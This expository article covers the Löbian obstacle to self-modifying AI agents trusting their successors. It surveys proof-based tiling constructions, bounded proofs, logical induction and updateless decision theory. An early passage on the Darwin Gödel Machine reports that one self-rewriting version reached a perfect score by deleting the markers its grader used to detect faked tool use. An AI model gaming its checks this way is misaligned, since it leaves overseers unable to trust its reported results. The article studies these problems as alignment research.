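The other problem comes from the requirement that a rewrite be strictly better than carrying on. If the machine carries on, it remains a Gödel machine, and it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves that every rewrite is good, so the suggester might by chance propose the best one and the machine would accept it. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that the current rewrite is better than carrying on. There are exceptions. For example, the machine may be able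 to prove that it should take a reward that is available only now and is larger than anything it could still earn by waiting.

Schmidhuber expects some simple rewrites to be easy to justify, such as one that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher with negligible overhead. The machine can prove that the faster subroutine gives the same outputs as the old one. But the purpose of a faster searcher is to examine more proofs in the time available. To prove that examining more proofs leads to better rewrites, the machine has to assume that rewrites with valid proofs are good, which is line 2 again.

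The best-known system to take up the idea, described by Zhang, Hu and colleagues in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), replaced proof with testing on the grounds that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. It is a program that uses a language model to write software and can edit its own code, but not the model's weights. It tests each new version of itself on programming tasks and keeps a growing archive of versions from which to develop others. During the experiment, the share of tasks it solved on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%.

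Löb's theorem does not restrict this procedure, because counting how many tasks a program solves does not require proving that a theory is sound. But a good score supports a version only as far as the tests represent what its developers want. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded versions for no longer pretending to have used software tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect the pretence.

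### Does the obstacle matter for real AI?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a simple model in which they could state one difficulty of self-modification exactly and begin to work on it. They did not claim that the obstacle would block AI development, or that their agent was a good design for an AI. MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would act only on formal proofs, but considered an agent that did so the best formal model then available of how an agent could reason about a smarter successor.

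Fallenstein and Soares also call the assumption that agents reason by formal logic unrealistic, but they give reasons for studying it. Logic is well suited to reasoning about source code, though poorly suited to reasoning about the physical world, so a self-improving AI would probably use it whenever it needed very high confidence in some property of its successor's code. They also expected similar problems to appear in systems that do not use proofs, and the procrastination paradox does appear in such systems.

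Critics with experience in machine learning and program verification doubted that the problem would arise in practice. They argued that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without first proving that their reasoning is sound, and that it is not clear why an AI should be different. The defenders replied that human self-prediction often fails and would be far too unreliable for an AI that rewrites itself many times. If a person whose mind ran on a computer made a billion small changes to it, and each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the person's values, one would expect about a thousand corruptions. The defenders knew of no way other than formal proof to make the risk of each change small enough.

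This is a good argument for wanting great reliability, but it does not show that proofs would provide it. A proof that a change is safe depends on axioms about the hardware and the surrounding world, and these may be wrong more than one time in a million. The argument also assumes that an AI would improve through a very long series of changes that nobody could test or undo.

The critics also pointed out that engineers routinely prove things about programs, although in theory no method works for all programs. The defenders agreed, and said that the Löbian obstacle concerns only one kind of successor, an agent that follows the same rule as its parent, a rule that the parent's designers have already judged safe. Nobody expects an agent to judge every possible successor, so the defenders said their problem had nothing to do with undecidability.

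A better objection is that the parent can choose a successor that is easy to analyse. It could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list, for each group, which groups the successor's actions might lead to. If no path leads from the present group to a harmful one, the successor is safe, and a program can check this in finite time. The proof doesn't involve what the successor will prove, so the parent doesn't need line 2.

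The defenders thought this would work only as long as the parent could describe its successor's behaviour. In a line of agents where each designs a smarter one, the first cannot know how the millionth will work. It can only argue that every agent in the line approves only safe successors, which requires trusting proofs it will never see. When the critics suggested that every change should come with a safety proof, the defenders answered that the agents in the 2013 paper already follow this rule. The critics considered the rule safe because they believed that whatever has a proof is true, but the agent cannot prove this about its own theory.

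Neither side could point to a real system that had run into the obstacle or had clearly escaped it, and the defenders admitted they had only toy models. Their argument assumes that the successor may change everything about itself, including whatever keeps it safe. Suppose all of a robot's commands pass through a small program that blocks dangerous movements. If the successor cannot alter this program, engineers can verify it once, regardless of how the successor reasons. But if the successor may replace the program whenever it proves the replacement is safe, approving the successor means trusting its future proofs, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

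## Which changes to the logic let such an agent trust its successor?

Löb's theorem prevents a parent agent from proving that the theory it shares with a child of its own kind is sound, but not from establishing the other facts it needs to approve the child. The parent can check the child's code and fallback, and *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows how it can allow for accidents during installation, such as a cosmic ray corrupting the child.

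Researchers say that agents *tile* if each can approve a successor similar to itself. Proposals for making proof-based agents tile have to work without a proof of soundness, and each has a drawback.

### The procrastination paradox as a test

A repair can also make an agent trust its successor too much. In the procrastination paradox, an agent that wants a button pressed always leaves it for its later self, so the button is never pressed. In Fallenstein and Soares's formal version, pressing the button now is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the same agent achieves at the next step. The agent presses by default, unless it can prove that waiting is at least as good. If its theory contains its own soundness schema, it can prove this at every step by relying on the next step, so it always waits.

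Such a theory is inconsistent anyway, so the test matters more for repairs that are consistent. "The button gets pressed at some time" is a Σ1 sentence, and a consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 sentence. An agent that uses such a theory might therefore prove that the button will get pressed when it never will. If the theory is sound, no such proof exists.

### Infinite descent

In the chain of theories from T₇ down to T₀, each theory proves the soundness schema for the one below, and the chain ends at T₀. Marcello Herreshoff found a way to number the theories upwards instead, so that there is no last one. Each theory Tₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ, this axiom:

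*If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then: if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.*

The diagonal lemma makes it possible to define all these theories together, even though each refers to the next. For any particular n, PA proves that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, so Tₙ proves the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent that uses T₀ can approve a child that uses T₁, which can approve a grandchild that uses T₂, and so on without end.

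Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly, because no theory proves the schema for itself. But without the condition on n, a similar argument would show that all the theories are inconsistent. The condition blocks that argument because PA can prove the condition for each n separately but cannot prove that it holds for every n, which would amount to proving that ZF is consistent.

The proof that T₀ is consistent begins by supposing that ZF is not. Some smallest number n would then code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. The extra axioms of Tₙ would have no effect, so Tₙ would be equivalent to PA. Tₙ₋₁ would be PA with the soundness schema for PA, and so on back to T₀. ZF can prove every theory in such a finite chain consistent. ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZF would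 prove that it is, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent ZF could do. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because any contradiction provable in Tₙ₊₁ would also be provable in Tₙ.

This construction gives up soundness, because every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. To prove this with Löb's theorem, let A be the sentence "for every n, Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent".

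1. Suppose PA proves A. Every Tₙ contains PA, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent.
2. By its axiom, Tₙ then proves that if n does not code a contradiction in ZF, ZF is inconsistent.
3. If n does code a contradiction in ZF, then ZF is inconsistent anyway. So Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent.
4. PA can carry out lines 1 to 3 for all n at once, so it proves "if PA proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A.

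If ZF is consistent, these theories fail the procrastination test. A device that searches for a contradiction in ZF, and presses the button when it finds one, would search forever. But T₀ proves that the device will eventually press the button, so an agent that uses T₀ could approve the device and leave the job to it.

### Giving up part of the schema to regain soundness

At a workshop in December 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a sound version of the descent. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein 2013) keeps the condition on n, with ZFC in place of ZF, but replaces the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ with the single sentence Con(Tₙ₊₁). Almost the same argument shows that the theories are consistent, so the new axioms are true and the theories are sound.

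PA can prove that the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ implies the Π1 instances of the schema, so Tₙ proves that every Π1 theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true. Agents that use these theories can pass on a goal such as "at every time t, the world has not been destroyed" if a program can check the condition for each t. They can't use the same argument to pass on the goal that the button gets pressed at some time.

Each theory in the sequence proves everything the next one proves and also proves that the next one is consistent, so every handover still loses some theorems. But logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and a sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever. Fallenstein concludes that from some point on, all the theories have the same strength by this measure. A line of agents can start at that point and continue indefinitely.

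Fallenstein and Soares show that the restriction to Π1 sentences still allows agents to compare total rewards over an infinite future, if later rewards count for less and the weights have a finite sum. An action is then at least as good as the fallback exactly when, for all times s and t, what the action has earned by s plus the most it could still earn afterwards is at least what the fallback has earned by t. If a program can compute the expected rewards and weights, checking each pair of times is a finite calculation, so the whole claim is a Π1 sentence. An agent with this goal also has a reason not to procrastinate, because pressing the button later earns less.

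### Trust for an unknown number of steps

Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* lets every agent in the line use the same theory. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for some natural number, but no axiom gives its value. The theory T also has an axiom for each sentence φ(κ):

*If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).*

For example, suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let "v is safe for t replacements" mean that version v, and any versions that follow it through up to t replacements, leave the file alone. The system installs a new version v only if T proves that v is safe for κ replacements. The system's designers have checked that it leaves the file alone until the first replacement, and T can verify this. T can then prove that the system itself is safe for κ replacements:

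1. If κ = 0, this is what the designers have already checked.
2. If κ > 0, any version v that the system installs has a proof in T that v is safe for κ replacements.
3. By the axiom, v is safe for κ − 1 replacements.
4. Together with the replacement that installed v, this makes κ replacements.

The system therefore meets the condition it imposes on its successors, so it can approve an identical copy. The copy uses the same theory and the same κ, so its level of trust is no lower than the original's.

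Löb's theorem applies to a sentence φ only if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and the axiom is weaker than that. Even for the sentence 0 = 1, which doesn't mention κ, the axiom only lets T prove that if κ > 0, then T is consistent, and T can't prove that κ > 0.

The theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect. If the axioms are true when κ is 6, then everything T proves is true when κ is 6, which is what the axioms require when κ is 7. The same reasoning works for every number. The proof of safety holds for all values of κ, so a person outside the system can conclude that the file is safe forever.

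This conclusion depends on the agent not knowing the value of κ. If someone added the axiom κ = 7, a proof of safety for κ replacements would cover only seven. The system could then approve a version whose line of successors overwrote the file at the eighth replacement. So an agent must not be able to find out what κ means, for instance by treating a counter in its hardware as κ.

The procrastination test shows another limitation of T. A theorem of T must hold when κ is 0, where T is no stronger than PA, so any theorem that doesn't mention κ is already a theorem of PA. The trust axiom therefore gives the agent no new way to prove that a successor will press the button at some time. The agent won't procrastinate because of this axiom, but it also can't use the axiom to delegate an open-ended task, even to a successor that would complete it.

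### An implementation in a proof assistant

These constructions existed only on paper until Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, implemented the logical part of a related one. They used HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step) based on higher-order logic, or HOL. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself, and theory alone might give a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie.

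Fallenstein and Kumar use two copies of HOL. The outer copy is the logic of the proof assistant, and the inner copy is a mathematical description of that logic within it. Kumar and other colleagues had already proved in the outer copy that every theorem of the inner copy is true in every model, meaning every interpretation that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that constructs a model in which a given sentence has the same meaning as it has in the outer copy. If the sentence is a theorem of the inner copy, it is true in that model and therefore true.

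The construction assumes that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists, an uncountably infinite size that can't be reached from smaller ones by forming the set of all subsets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Proofs in the inner copy cannot use this assumption, so the result covers only one round of trust. If the construction assumes two such cardinals, the inner proofs can assume one, and so on. By Gödel's second theorem, the outer assumptions must always be stronger than the inner ones.

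*Model polymorphism* handles all these levels in one theorem. Let L(t) mean roughly that there are t inaccessible cardinals of increasing size. To install a version v of the operating system, the current version requires a proof in HOL that for every t, if L(t), then v is safe for t replacements. Fallenstein and Kumar prove that if HOL has such a proof, then for every t, L(t + 1) implies that v is safe for t replacements. Trusting the proof requires one extra cardinal, but installing v leaves one fewer replacement to cover. So L(t + 1) implies that the current version is safe for t + 1 replacements. The current version therefore meets the condition it imposes on v.

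A designer who wants safety for every t still has to assume L(t) for every t. That assumption follows from the existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*, a much larger infinite size that set theorists commonly study. If successors must leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, a much simpler approach works. The designer once verifies the proof checker and proves that its logic is reliable, then has the system check that each new version contains the same mechanism.

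The automation took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. According to MIRI, the main unexpected difficulty was that one definition in HOL can apply to many types of object. The software has to match each use of such a definition separately, and it cannot copy the type that contains the model into the model.

Fallenstein and Kumar did not build an agent that used these proofs. Kumar's team later tried to build one in Botworld, a simulated world of robots that can reprogram themselves. In an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Kumar described proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection as a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and better understood what a prototype would require.

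### Theories with too little arithmetic

Another approach is to weaken the arithmetic until Gödel's second theorem no longer applies. Starting in the 1990s, the logician Dan Willard constructed theories that prove their own consistency. Each has an axiom stating that no proof from the theory's axioms, including this one, leads to a contradiction. The diagonal lemma makes such an axiom easy to write down. The hard part was showing that the theory remains consistent with the axiom added, since adding such an axiom to PA makes PA inconsistent.

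Willard's theories take as basic only operations that don't produce larger numbers, such as subtraction and division. They don't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. This limits what they can prove about proofs, which are coded as numbers. Condition D2 depends on joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A. The joined proof is about as long as the two together, but its code is roughly the product of their codes, just as joining two three-digit numbers gives a six-digit one. A theory that can't prove that products exist can't prove in general that the joined proof exists, so D2 fails and the proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at line 4.

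How much arithmetic a theory must give up to assert its own consistency depends on which proofs the assertion covers. Some of Willard's theories prove that any two numbers have a sum, but their consistency statements cover only proofs in a restricted format without intermediate lemmas. To cover ordinary proofs, a theory must give up even the claim that every number has a next number. Robert Solovay showed that a consistent theory that proves this claim and a modest amount of other arithmetic cannot prove that no ordinary proof leads to a contradiction.

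A program that counts to x, and does so y times, takes at least x × y steps. A theory that can't prove that this product always exists can't prove that the program finishes for all x and y. Nested loops are common in software, so an agent restricted to such a theory could not verify ordinary programs in the usual way.

A proof of consistency also does not immediately let the agent approve a successor. PA derives the truth of a theory's Π1 theorems from the theory's consistency by turning any counterexample to a theorem into a refutation of it. That refutation may have a very large code, and a theory that cannot prove that large numbers exist may be unable to prove that the refutation exists.

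### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor's proposal in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) keeps the arithmetic unchanged but changes what the parent has to prove. It considers a program that is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. The program should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but no chain of successors should ever lead to a program that refuses chocolate.

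A program is *good* if every program in every such chain, including the first, takes the chocolate. An obvious design, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts a program Y if and only if T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, Bot is good. "Bot is good" amounts to "for every Y, if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good". When Y is a program that plainly refuses chocolate, this implies that T is consistent. A sound T can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that Bot is good, and Bot rejects a copy of itself.

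Payor replaces "good" with a condition that we can call *certified*. A program is certified if it takes the chocolate and, for every Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is certified. The definition refers to itself only inside "T proves", so the diagonal lemma can supply it. New Bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly if T proves that Y is certified. "New Bot is certified" then amounts to:

*For every Y, if T proves that Y is certified, then T proves that Y is certified.*

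T proves this trivially, so New Bot accepts a copy of itself. It also accepts the original Bot and every program that Bot would accept.

If T is sound, certified programs are good. A certified program takes the chocolate, and T proves that its successor is certified. Since T is sound, the successor is certified, so it takes the chocolate too, and the same argument applies to each later successor. This argument cannot be carried out within T. T proves that New Bot takes the chocolate, but it proves only that each successor will have a proof of certification. The designers therefore have to trust that T is sound, and New Bot accepts a copy of itself without proving that the copy is good.

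This weaker condition works because every program in the chain must take the chocolate itself, but it fails the procrastination test. Suppose we call a program certified if it presses the button or hands over to a program that T proves is certified. Let W be a program that always hands over to a copy of itself. Then "W is certified" is true exactly when T proves it. This makes it a Henkin sentence, so T proves it by Löb's theorem. An agent that followed Payor's rule would therefore approve W, which never presses the button. The soundness of T doesn't prevent this, because W really is certified under this definition.

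Payor describes the result as brittle and specific to the problem, and credits the idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier. New Bot rejects a program that accepts Y whenever T proves that T proves that Y is certified. If T is sound, that program is just as safe, but approving it would require T to trust its own proofs. Payor suspects that the original difficulty comes from using one proof of fixed length to justify relying on proofs of any length, but has no clear explanation why.

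A commenter objected that a self-referential definition like Payor's usually has infinitely many solutions, so New Bot might trust exact copies of itself but not variants that use another version of "certified". The commenter withdrew the objection after noticing that, by Löb's theorem, all versions are provably equivalent.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an earlier discussion of the same problem, includes a different rule that someone named Wei suggested by email. Under this rule, X accepts Y if PA proves that Y always takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. X trivially meets this condition, so it accepts a copy of itself. But no descendant may accept a program that X would reject, even if the descendant has a better way of recognising safe programs.

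Another commenter asked whether Payor's agent could accept a small, shrinking risk instead of demanding proof. If the risk of failure were one in a thousand for the first successor and halved with each generation, the total risk would stay below two in a thousand, no matter how many successors followed. Payor agreed that a realistic agent might need to work with probabilities, but asked what would justify trusting those probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski has since sketched tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility instead of relying on proofs.

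## Do the limits survive bounded proofs and probabilistic belief?

Gödel's and Löb's theorems place no limit on the length of a proof, and the agents in the last two sections act only on what they can prove. Real agents have limited time and memory, and they act on uncertain beliefs. If proof length is limited, a theory can prove something about its own reliability, but this takes more work as the limit grows. Probabilities let an agent trust its later self without a proof, but the known theorems either hold only in the long run or assume much of that trust in advance.

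### Consistency up to a given length

Let Con(T, n) be the finite consistency statement "no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If T is consistent and includes a little arithmetic, it proves Con(T, n) for each particular n, because the proof can be a finite check that no string of up to n symbols is a proof of 0 = 1. By Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove Con(T), which covers all n at once.

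The exhaustive check needs a proof whose length grows exponentially with n. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that such proofs can't be extremely short, and asked whether they could at least be of polynomial length, meaning no longer than some fixed power of n. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, states what logicians have established since:

*Let T be a consistent theory that extends Buss's weak arithmetic S¹₂ and whose axioms a program can recognise in polynomial time. Then for some ε > 0, every proof of Con(T, n) in T has at least n^ε symbols. If T also has finitely many axioms and can code any finite sequence of its objects, it has proofs of Con(T, n) of polynomial length.*

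PA and ZF have infinitely many axioms, but these follow a few simple patterns, and Pudlák proved the polynomial bound for them too.

The lower bound comes from a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof of n symbols or fewer". The sentence is true, so any proof of it has more than n symbols. But T can derive it from a finite consistency statement in a few steps, so any proof of that statement must also be long. The upper bound comes from adapting the usual consistency proof, which needs a definition of truth. By Tarski's theorem, T cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and T can define truth for those.

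Gödel's second theorem follows from the lower bound. Writing the number n takes only about log n symbols, so if T proved Con(T), substituting n would give a proof of Con(T, n) in about log n symbols. For large n, this is fewer than the n^ε symbols the lower bound requires.

These results partly help a parent agent that wants to approve a child with the same theory. In the registers example, the parent could not prove that its child would never find a proof that 3 × 5 is 12. If the child ignores proofs of more than n symbols, the parent can prove this. A proof of 3 × 5 = 12 within that limit, joined to the short refutation of 3 × 5 = 12, would make a contradiction only slightly longer than n, and T can prove that it has no contradiction that short. For theories with finitely many axioms, and proofs that may name an object once they have shown that it exists, Pudlák puts the length of that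 consistency proof between roughly n/(log n)² and a constant multiple of n. The parent can therefore write one proof about as long as the longest its child may use, instead of examining exponentially many.

The method works for claims that have a short refutation if they are false. The claim "The file will never be overwritten" may first fail after an enormous number of steps, so its refutation may be far longer than n. The parent must also already trust T, since an inconsistent T would prove Con(T, n) too.

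A child with a stronger theory may be much harder to approve. Pudlák conjectured that if the child uses T with Con(T) as an extra axiom, T has no polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements for the child's theory. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) points out that proving this conjecture would establish P ≠ NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) still treats it as a conjecture. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) observes that, if it is right, a theory has short proofs of its own bounded consistency but needs long ones for the next stronger theory.

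However, a parent can approve some children that use strictly stronger theories without needing very long proofs. Freund and Pakhomov add to PA a "slow" consistency statement, which asserts the consistency of larger and larger parts of PA, but only as far as the values of an extremely fast-growing function exist. PA cannot prove this statement, but it can prove that the enlarged theory has no proof of a contradiction of length up to n, and the lengths of these PA proofs are polynomial in n.

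Proof length also matters to people who trust only a theory weaker than PA. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), related conjectures imply that any proof they would accept could rule out only contradictions in PA that are much shorter than the proof itself. Such a proof might not convince them that searching for a contradiction is pointless.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

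Löb's theorem fails when proof length has one fixed limit. For any sentence A and any particular number k, T proves "if T proves A in at most k symbols, then A". If such a proof exists, T proves A, and the implication follows. If none exists, T can prove that by a check of every string of up to k symbols. Every real machine has some limit, so this might seem to free real machines from the theorem.

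But the theorem returns when a single argument has to cover every limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves the following:

*Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose T proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k). Then there is a number K such that T proves p(k) for all k greater than K.*

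T must be able to represent computable functions, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations in proofs. How fast f has to grow depends on how many symbols T needs to confirm that a proof of a given length exists. Critch expects that in real proof checkers this number is roughly proportional to the proof's length, in which case f only has to outgrow the logarithm of k.

The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem but also tracks proof lengths. It replaces the self-referential sentence S with S(k), which is "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Here g(k) grows faster than log k but slower than f(k).

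1. Suppose S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. T can confirm that this proof exists, and by joining the pieces it obtains a proof of p(k). For large k, the result has fewer than f(k) symbols.
2. By the assumption of the theorem, p(k) then holds. So T has proved, for all large k, that if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). This is S(k) itself.
3. The general proof of S(k) has some fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so for large k the result has fewer than g(k).
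4. The condition in S(k) is therefore met, and p(k) follows.

Suppose a designer wants to prove in T that, whatever limit k an agent runs with, a safety claim p(k) is true if the agent finds a proof of it. By Critch's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves p(k) for all large k. Limited resources therefore do not remove the Löbian obstacle. They do help a parent that chooses a particular limit and proves the result for that limit, but by the lower bound on Con(T, n), the proof gets longer as the limit rises.

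Critch also puts the theorem to constructive use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Critch's version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise.

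Two copies of FairBot cooperate if their proof limit k is large enough, even though each seems to wait for the other until both run out of proofs to try. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, all of them at first gave the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. Let p(k) be the statement that the two copies with limit k cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. T can prove this for every k, so by Critch's theorem p(k) is true once k is large enough. The same holds for differently written programs that follow a similar rule.

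The circular reasoning is harmless here because the programs make p(k) true by acting on a proof of it. A proof that an action is safe doesn't make the action safe, so an agent can't establish its successor's safety in this way.

### Knowing one's own probabilities approximately

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But a system that always knows its own probabilities exactly still runs into a contradiction. Let D be the sentence "the system assigns D a probability below 30%". If the system assigns D a probability below 30%, it knows that D is true and must assign it 100%. If it assigns D 30% or more, it knows that D is false and must assign it 0%.

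Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a weaker principle in 2013. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

*If the probability of A lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it lies strictly between a and b.*

The system then knows each of its probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. Christiano and colleagues proved that some assignment of probabilities to all sentences satisfies both this principle and the ordinary laws of probability.

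D now causes no contradiction. Its probability can't be below 30%, because then the system would be certain of this and give D 100%. It can't be above 30% either, because then the system would be certain of that and give D 0%. So it is exactly 30%. The system is certain that the probability lies between 29.9% and 30.1%, but gives a 30% chance that it is below 30%.

The drawback is that the system is certain of at least one false statement about itself, the sentence "you assign me a probability less than 100%". If the sentence's probability were below 100%, the system would be certain of that, and so would give the sentence 100% after all. The probability must therefore be 100%, which makes the sentence false. Yet the system is also certain that the probability exceeds 99%, 99.9% and every other figure below 100%. Condition D1, which the proof of Löb's theorem relies on, fails here if we read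 □A as "the system is certain of A", because the system is certain of this sentence without being certain that it is certain.

No computer could run such a system in practice, and approximate self-knowledge does not remove the procrastination paradox.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a logical inductor, a reasoner that a computer could run in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day, while a separate process keeps proving theorems. Each probability is treated as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

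Garrabrant and colleagues derive a form of self-trust from this condition. In the limit, the inductor assigns a sentence at least 95% probability given that it will assign that sentence more than 95% probability on a specified later day. This holds even if the sentence's current unconditional probability is low.

This is a stronger condition than expecting one's beliefs not to drift in a known direction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a reasoner could meet the weaker condition and still distrust its later self. For example, it might give a sentence 50% probability now and expect to give it 100% later if it is false and 0% if it is true. Its expected later probability would be 50%, but it would consider either later value wrong.

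The theorem must also cover self-referential sentences such as "on that later day, the inductor will assign this sentence a probability below 50%". If the later probability is exactly 50%, the sentence is false, so the inductor gives it a very low probability when conditioning on that exact value, but about 50% when conditioning only on the later probability being extremely close to 50%. Its trust in its later beliefs therefore depends on conditioning on approximate probabilities, much as Christiano's principle replaces exact values with ranges.

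A logical inductor's confidence in its own theory T is similarly limited. It comes to believe that T has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length, even if that length grows very quickly from day to day. But unless T proves Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, the inductor never approaches certainty about Con(T).

All these properties hold only in the limit. They don't bound the error on any particular day, and the inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to an agent that has to decide tomorrow whether to replace itself.

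### Trusting one's later choices

An agent might trust its later beliefs and still want to change its later actions. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that maximises its expected money after seeing heads refuses to pay, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself to pay.

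Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) removes this motive by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport ask when an agent using UDT has no reason to modify itself. They describe the agent by a policy, a table that gives its response to each observation. A self-modifying action sets the agent's response to some other observation, and each such action has a counterpart that looks the same but leaves the agent unmodified. For instance, a robot might solder its own circuits or only pretend to.

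The theorems need a *fairness assumption*, which in its simplest form says that the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Without such an assumption, the world could reward agents for modifying themselves, or punish them for being written in a particular programming language.

Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1, which picks the whole policy at once. Any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it. By fairness, the two are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one big calculation settles everything in advance and leaves no later decision to trust. It also conflicts with the Vingean principle, because the agent knows all its later actions.

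Theorem 2 concerns UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately and can therefore fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If each time it thinks the other press is more than two thirds likely to be red, it will press red both times and get $5.

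The theorem rules out such cases with a *coordination assumption*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good to the agent when considered on its own. Given this and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The paper's objection is that trust is "proven directly from the assumption" that the agent avoids traps of this kind, which amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

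Theorem 3 is meant to make the agent reason about how it decides. Each self-modifying action can now fix only one response, and that response cannot be another self-modification. Let m be such an action, available at one observation, that fixes the response r at another observation.

1. Taking m is worth the same as taking its look-alike when the agent would respond with r anyway. This is a finer-grained fairness assumption.
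2. That is worth no more than the best pair of responses to the two observations.
3. Suppose the agent knows only that its later response will be "the one that belongs to the best pair". Its best action now is then worth at least as much as the best pair. Demski and colleagues call this assumption *Faith in Joint Argmax*.
4. The agent is certain that the later response from the best pair is also the one that looks best on its own. This is again a coordination assumption.
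5. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so it is certain that it will choose the response that looks best on its own. Assuming this response therefore adds nothing, and m is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

The agent doesn't need to know which response it will choose, so the result satisfies the Vingean principle, at least formally. But Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to know how good its choice will be, or to overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the principle. The agent also has to form expectations about its own expectations, which raises the problems of self-knowledge again.

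Theorem 4, an earlier variant in an appendix, requires such faith about only one choice at a time, but it also assumes that learning one response never changes which other response is best.

All four theorems show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. It may be indifferent, and its values may be harmful from the start.

### Attempts to remove the assumptions

Logical induction, which seems a natural way to give the agent realistic beliefs, is hard to combine with UDT. UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, which are nearly arbitrary in a logical inductor. UDT also needs probabilities for everything the agent might observe. An agent that learns by thinking would have to count its entire state of belief as an observation, and the sentence describing that state is longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed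 a way to extend the inductor to such long sentences, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that this extension, together with some further conditions, would yield a good theorem.

*Communication & Trust* (2025), a follow-up, drops the special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, it instead treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, and Demski considers it an incremental improvement.

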